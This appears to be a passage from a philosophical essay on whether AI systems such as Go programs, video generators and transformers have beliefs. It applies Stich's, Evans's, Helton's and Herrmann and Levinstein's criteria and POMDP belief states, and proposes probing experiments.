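Stich calls a state "subdoxastic" if it helps to cause beliefs without being one. Early vision provides an example. In experiments by Julesz, each eye saw a 100-by-100 square of random black and white dots. The two squares were identical except that a section of one was shifted sideways, and people saw that section floating in front of the rest or behind it. Their visual systems must have measured the shift, but they could report only the depth.

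According to Stich, beliefs differ from such states in two ways. People can normally become aware of what they believe. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose a student believes that if a certain rule holds in English, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If the student also believes that the rule holds, they will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If their brain merely uses the rule to process speech, they won't draw that conclusion.

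Nobody knows how to test a Go network for awareness, so inference is the more useful mark here. Even in people, a state could have one mark without the other. A later work with the same title as Stich's, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who would judge that the rule holds if they thought about it, but still wouldn't draw the conclusion about Chomsky.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman held that vision is inference starting from the stimulation of the retina, and that the stimulations are therefore beliefs. Stich agrees that early vision may involve inference, but denies that only beliefs can take part in inference. If Stich is right, Leela's look-ahead doesn't show that Leela has beliefs, even if the network infers its first move from the consequences of its third.

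KataGo's misjudgement of rings looks like a locked-in state. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Similarly, when KataGo's search finds a line of play in which a ring dies, the program lowers its average for the moves that lead there, but the network's response to the original position stays the same, so it would make the same mistake if the position came up in another game. The program can still act on the search's result, much as a person can trust a ruler over their eyes. This makes the search's average a better candidate for a belief than the network's rating, which is more like an appearance.

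### Whether one game leaves room for inference

Even the search's average is used only to help choose moves. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, reports an argument by the philosopher Gareth Evans that makes this look like a serious limitation. A rat that has fallen ill from eating something will avoid it, and people might say the rat believes it is poisonous. But a person with that belief could avoid the food, keep it away from their family, feed it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance. Because the rat's state serves only one of the many purposes the person's belief can serve, calling it a belief adds nothing to the statement that the food made the rat ill and the rat now avoids it. Wright suggests that there would be more reason to credit the rat with the belief if it also moved the poison to a rival's feeding place and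 kept its young from eating it.

The information that a White group is dead has many uses within a game of Go, even though AlphaZero's only project is winning, which seems to make it like the rat. Black can leave the group alone, since capturing it would waste moves. White can threaten to rescue it to gain a move elsewhere. Either player can count the group's points when deciding whether to take risks.

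Researchers could test whether one state informs all of these decisions. KataGo would be a good subject because its network estimates move probabilities, the chance of winning, the final score and the owner of each point. Suppose researchers edited the network's state for a group of stones from "dead" to "alive". If that state informs all of the estimates, the group's points should change owner and the score should shift by about twice the group's size plus the territory involved. The chance of winning should change a lot in a close game and hardly at all in a one-sided one. If only the ownership estimate changed, the state would be more like the visual system's measurement of shifted dots.

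The design of these programs limits inference in other ways. A network's layers run in a fixed order, so a conclusion reached in a late layer can't be a premise in an earlier one. Search allows more inference, because the result of one evaluation affects which position the program examines next. But AlphaZero's search passes back little more than a number from each position. A human player who noticed in one line of play that a group was short of liberties could use this fact in every other line where it mattered. AlphaZero's search doesn't carry the fact over, so the network has to detect it again in each line.

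Evans also proposed a requirement on all thought, the Generality Constraint. Someone who can think that the corner group is dead and that the centre group is large must also be able to think that the corner group is large and that the centre group is dead. A thinker who can think that *a* is *F* must be able to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* they have a conception of, and that *b* is *F*, for every other thing *b* they can think about. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, point out that Evans excluded senseless combinations, such as "Caesar is prime", and conceded that people's thoughts may fit the constraint only approximately. They add that a strict version is implausible and that a version lax in every respect excludes almost nothing.

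The Othello network does well by this standard, since it handled edited boards that no legal game could produce. But Evans held that each thought combines two abilities, one for thinking of the thing and one for thinking of the property. The network might instead have an unrelated label for each state of each square. Training a probe for "mine" on half the squares and testing it on the other half would help show which is the case.

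A thinker with a narrow subject can still meet the constraint, which only requires thinkers to recombine what they can already think about. Carruthers (2012) even argues that the well-motivated versions of the constraint support the claim that invertebrates have concepts.

Stich's standard is harder for a Go program to meet. A human player who is told that they will win a prize if they kill a corner group could combine this with what they see on the board. KataGo can't take in a new conditional like that, even one about Go, unless a programmer rewrites part of the program. Its states can combine only in ways fixed by its training and design, so on a strict reading of Stich they aren't beliefs. But *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* objects to using inferential integration or sensitivity to evidence to deny that people's non-verbal states are beliefs, since their verbal states also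 meet such criteria imperfectly. It seems better to treat integration as a matter of degree, in which case a Go program has some, but only within Go.

### Four conditions without sentences

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose a more measurable set of requirements in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They were writing about language models, and their probes try to detect whether a model internally marks a sentence as true. A state counts as more belief-like the better it meets four conditions:

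- **Accuracy:** what the probe reads is mostly true, on questions that the model should be able to answer.
- **Coherence:** the readings are consistent with each other, and the method also works for combinations such as "A and B".
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, in a role appropriate to belief, to produce its output.

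A probe's accuracy alone can be misleading. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true statements from false ones well. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones.

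In Go, researchers could score a probe for "this group will survive" on positions where exhaustive analysis has settled the answer. Rings would serve the same purpose as the negated statements, since a state that meant "high running count" would match survival on ordinary groups but not on doomed rings. For a video generator, researchers could simulate clips in which a ball rolls behind a screen, and compare the ball's true position with the probe's reading of it. Strange but possible events would be harder cases.

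Coherence needs more adaptation, because a position has no negation and nobody can rephrase it. The nearest thing to rephrasing is to rotate the board, which should leave the fate of every group unchanged. Probabilities also constrain each other. If a probe gives one group a 0.9 chance of surviving and another 0.8, the chance that both survive must be between 0.7 and 0.8. An evaluation should agree with the evaluations of the positions that follow it, too. Suppose a program would choose one move with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, and rates its chances of winning after them at 0.8 and 0.4. Its chance of winning now should be

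$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.68$$

A program that gave 0.9 would be incoherent, whatever the true chance. In a video generator, probe readings of different quantities should be consistent with one another. If probes place a ball one metre from a wall and moving towards it at a steady two metres a second, a probe for the time to impact should give half a second. A generator that relied on unconnected shortcuts could be fairly accurate about each quantity and still fail this test.

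To meet the uniformity condition, a probe trained on corner groups should also work on groups in the centre, and one trained on openings should work near the end of the game. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a state whose direction flips with the subject needs a different decoding. The Othello network would have seemed to fail for this reason if researchers had kept probing for black and white instead of "mine" and "yours". In video, probes for a ball's speed passed a similar test in two generators but not in a third. Failing uniformity is weaker evidence against belief than failing the other conditions, because Herrmann and Levinstein adopt it largely to make beliefs easier for people to find.

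This version of the use criterion requires more than showing that an edit changes the output. More accurate beliefs should help a system whatever its goal is, since a liar needs to know the facts as much as an honest person does. A Go program could try to win in one test and to lose in another. If correcting a state from "alive" to "dead" helped it in both tests, the program would be using the state as information. Researchers could also ask a video generator for one clip of a ball bouncing normally and another of a ball bouncing impossibly high. If the generator works out the impossible height from the normal one, changing its estimate of the normal height should change both clips.

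A state could do well on all four conditions and still be a supposition. Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, gives the example of a geometry student who supposes that some triangle has four sides in order to derive a contradiction. The student can draw as many inferences from this supposition as from a belief, but people usually only suppose what they infer from a supposition, whereas they believe what they infer from their beliefs. AlphaZero's network responds in the same way to a position on the real board and to the same position deep in the search. The search tree, which starts from the real position, separates the actual from the merely possible. So if the network's states include both beliefs and suppositions, the difference between them depends on the rest of the program.

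### The engineer's belief state

In robotics and planning, "belief" already has a technical meaning. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied methods from operations research to agents that have to act without seeing everything that matters. Such an agent can keep a *belief state* $b$, a probability distribution over the possible states of its surroundings. After it takes action $a$ and observes $o$, its new belief state is

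$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

$T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ changes state $s$ into $s'$, so the sum gives the probability the agent assigns to $s'$ before the new observation. $O(o \mid s')$ is the probability of observation $o$ if the state is now $s'$. The agent multiplies the sum by $O(o \mid s')$ for each possible state $s'$, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

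MIT's *Probabilistic discrete partially observable domains* (2023) uses the example of a tiger behind one of two doors. An agent can open a door, for a reward of 10 if it escapes and −100 if the tiger eats it. Or it can pay 1 to listen for the tiger, which gives the right door 85 per cent of the time. At first each door has a probability of 0.5. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so if the agent hears a roar on the left, the probability that the tiger is there becomes

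$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

Opening the right-hand door now would be worth $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$ on average, so the agent should listen again. A second roar on the left gives

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.85}{0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15} \approx 0.97$$

and opening the right-hand door is now worth about 6.7. If the second roar had come from the right instead, the probability would have gone back to 0.5.

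In Go, the players can see the whole board, so a belief state about the present position would always give probability 1 to the actual one. AlphaZero's uncertainty is about who will win, and it comes from future moves and from consequences that the program hasn't worked out. The engineer's update rule doesn't cover the second source, because when the search changes its average after examining more lines, the program has calculated more but observed nothing new. This still looks like revision, since people also revise beliefs by thinking harder.

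### Distributions inside trained networks

The planner in the tiger problem has a belief state because a programmer gave it one. Adam Shai and colleagues showed in 2024 that a network can develop something similar by itself. They trained transformers to predict sequences of symbols from simple random processes with a few hidden states. The researchers could calculate the probabilities that an ideal observer of each sequence would assign to the hidden states. With three states, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state, and the points from many sequences form an intricate fractal. A linear map from the network's activations to the triangle reproduced this fractal.

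Riechers (2026), in *The shape of beliefs and abstraction in neural networks*, reports that networks learn to effectively perform Bayesian updates over hidden states as they process a sequence. Riechers and colleagues then used what they learned from these small networks to find and steer such states in language models.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found that networks tend to split the world into parts and track each part separately. If each of ten doors may hide a tiger, a full probability distribution needs 1,023 numbers, but ten are enough if the doors are independent. But if there is exactly one tiger, the doors aren't independent. A roar from the third door should then lower the probability for all the others, and a network that treated each door separately would miss this. They also found that transformers favour splitting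 early in training even when it makes their predictions worse. So a network's estimates could each respond to evidence but fail to respond properly to one another, which is a failure of inference in Stich's sense.

Recurrent networks, which engineers often use for agents with memory, showed the same kind of splitting, but these networks were only predicting symbols. The Sokoban agent chooses actions and carries plans forward in its recurrent state, but it sees the whole maze, so it has little need for a distribution over hidden facts. A direct test would be to train a recurrent agent on the tiger problem, find the state that encodes the 0.97 probability that the tiger is behind a particular door, and change it to 0.5. If the agent then listened again when it would otherwise have opened a door, it would be using the distribution as an estimate of where the tiger is.

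None of this makes an engineer's belief state a belief in the philosopher's sense. A spreadsheet can apply the update rule without believing anything. A network that only predicts symbols comes closer to having beliefs, because it developed the distribution itself and can be wrong about the process that generates the symbols. But like Evans's rat, it uses its information for only one purpose. The tiger agent comes closer still if it plans. With a credence of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left, it opens the right-hand door to escape, but if a programmer gave it the goal of finding the tiger, it would open the left-hand door with the same credence. Its credence and its goal together explain what it does, as a person's beliefs and goals do. As in the lottery case, it remains open whether a credence of 0.97 amounts to plain belief.

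### What has to change for a belief to change

The tiger agent can update its estimate of where the tiger is, but not of how reliable its hearing is. If roars stopped indicating the tiger's location, it would still treat them as 85 per cent reliable. Helton argues that a mental state is a belief only if a subject who gets strong enough evidence against it is able to revise it with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have. The subject need not be inclined to revise it, so stubborn people can still have beliefs.

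The argument has two premises. The first is that someone with strong evidence against a belief is rationally obliged to revise it, at least if no other obligation outweighs this one. The second is that nobody has such an obligation unless they are able to meet it. Helton applies the argument to Sheryl, who has good evidence that the farmers' market isn't on Fridays but is unable to give up the idea that it is. Helton denies that Sheryl believes the market is on Fridays, even if she sincerely says it is and plans around it. A philosopher like Papineau, who rejects special norms of belief, would reject the first premise. The conclusion still has some appeal for machines, where the alternative is to credit a system with beliefs that no evidence could affect.

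With respect to rings, KataGo with fixed weights is like Sheryl, because its network learned nothing however many games it lost to the ring-building opponent. The developers' later training on ring positions doesn't count as revision, because Helton requires the subject to use mechanisms it has now, not new ones it might acquire. A network in the middle of self-play training is a better candidate for having beliefs, since the results of its games regularly change its weights. On this view, a general state such as "groups like this are safe" could be a belief during training and stop being one when engineers freeze the weights.

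Someone whose brain injury prevents them from forming lasting memories can still believe that a shop is open and change their mind for a few minutes when told it has closed, though the next day they may think it is open again. A frozen network with no memory can't make even this kind of temporary revision. KataGo's whole program can, because its search can override the network's evaluation of a ring of stones during a game, although the correction is lost afterwards.

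Herrmann and Levinstein distinguish changes to a language model's weights in training from changes while it processes a prompt, and leave open whether belief requires either kind to follow rules. One might expect general beliefs to need changes in the weights, and beliefs about the current situation to need only changes in activations. But an agent with memory can also revise general beliefs without any change to its weights. Suppose the tiger agent carries its belief state from one round to the next and includes in it two equally likely hypotheses, that its hearing is 85 per cent reliable and that it is 50 per cent reliable. It hears a roar on the left, opens the right-hand door, and finds the tiger there. The probability that its hearing is useless rises to

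$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.15} \approx 0.77$$

So revision requires that evidence about a claim can change the state that carries the claim, whether or not that state is in the weights.

A network's activity can change without the network revising anything. If White adds a stone that kills a group, the network's evaluation changes because the position has changed, and the earlier evaluation may have been right. A network without memory does not keep its earlier evaluation, so it cannot correct it. The clearest example of revision in a Go program is the search's average evaluation of a single position, which changes while the position stays the same.

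A video generator can adapt to what a clip shows without any change to its weights, as the probes for gravity indicated. This might be updating on evidence, or it might be more like accepting the premise of a story. To test for updating, researchers could show a generator real frames of a ball rolling behind a screen, then frames in which the screen lifts to reveal an empty floor. If the generator updates, a reading for "the ball is behind the screen" should stay high until the screen lifts and then drop.

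When a generator makes a clip frame by frame, it conditions each new frame on frames it has already produced. If it leaves a ball out of one frame, the ball's absence becomes part of the input for the next. Later frames may then be fully consistent with this mistake, even though the generator has received nothing that could count as evidence that the ball was gone.
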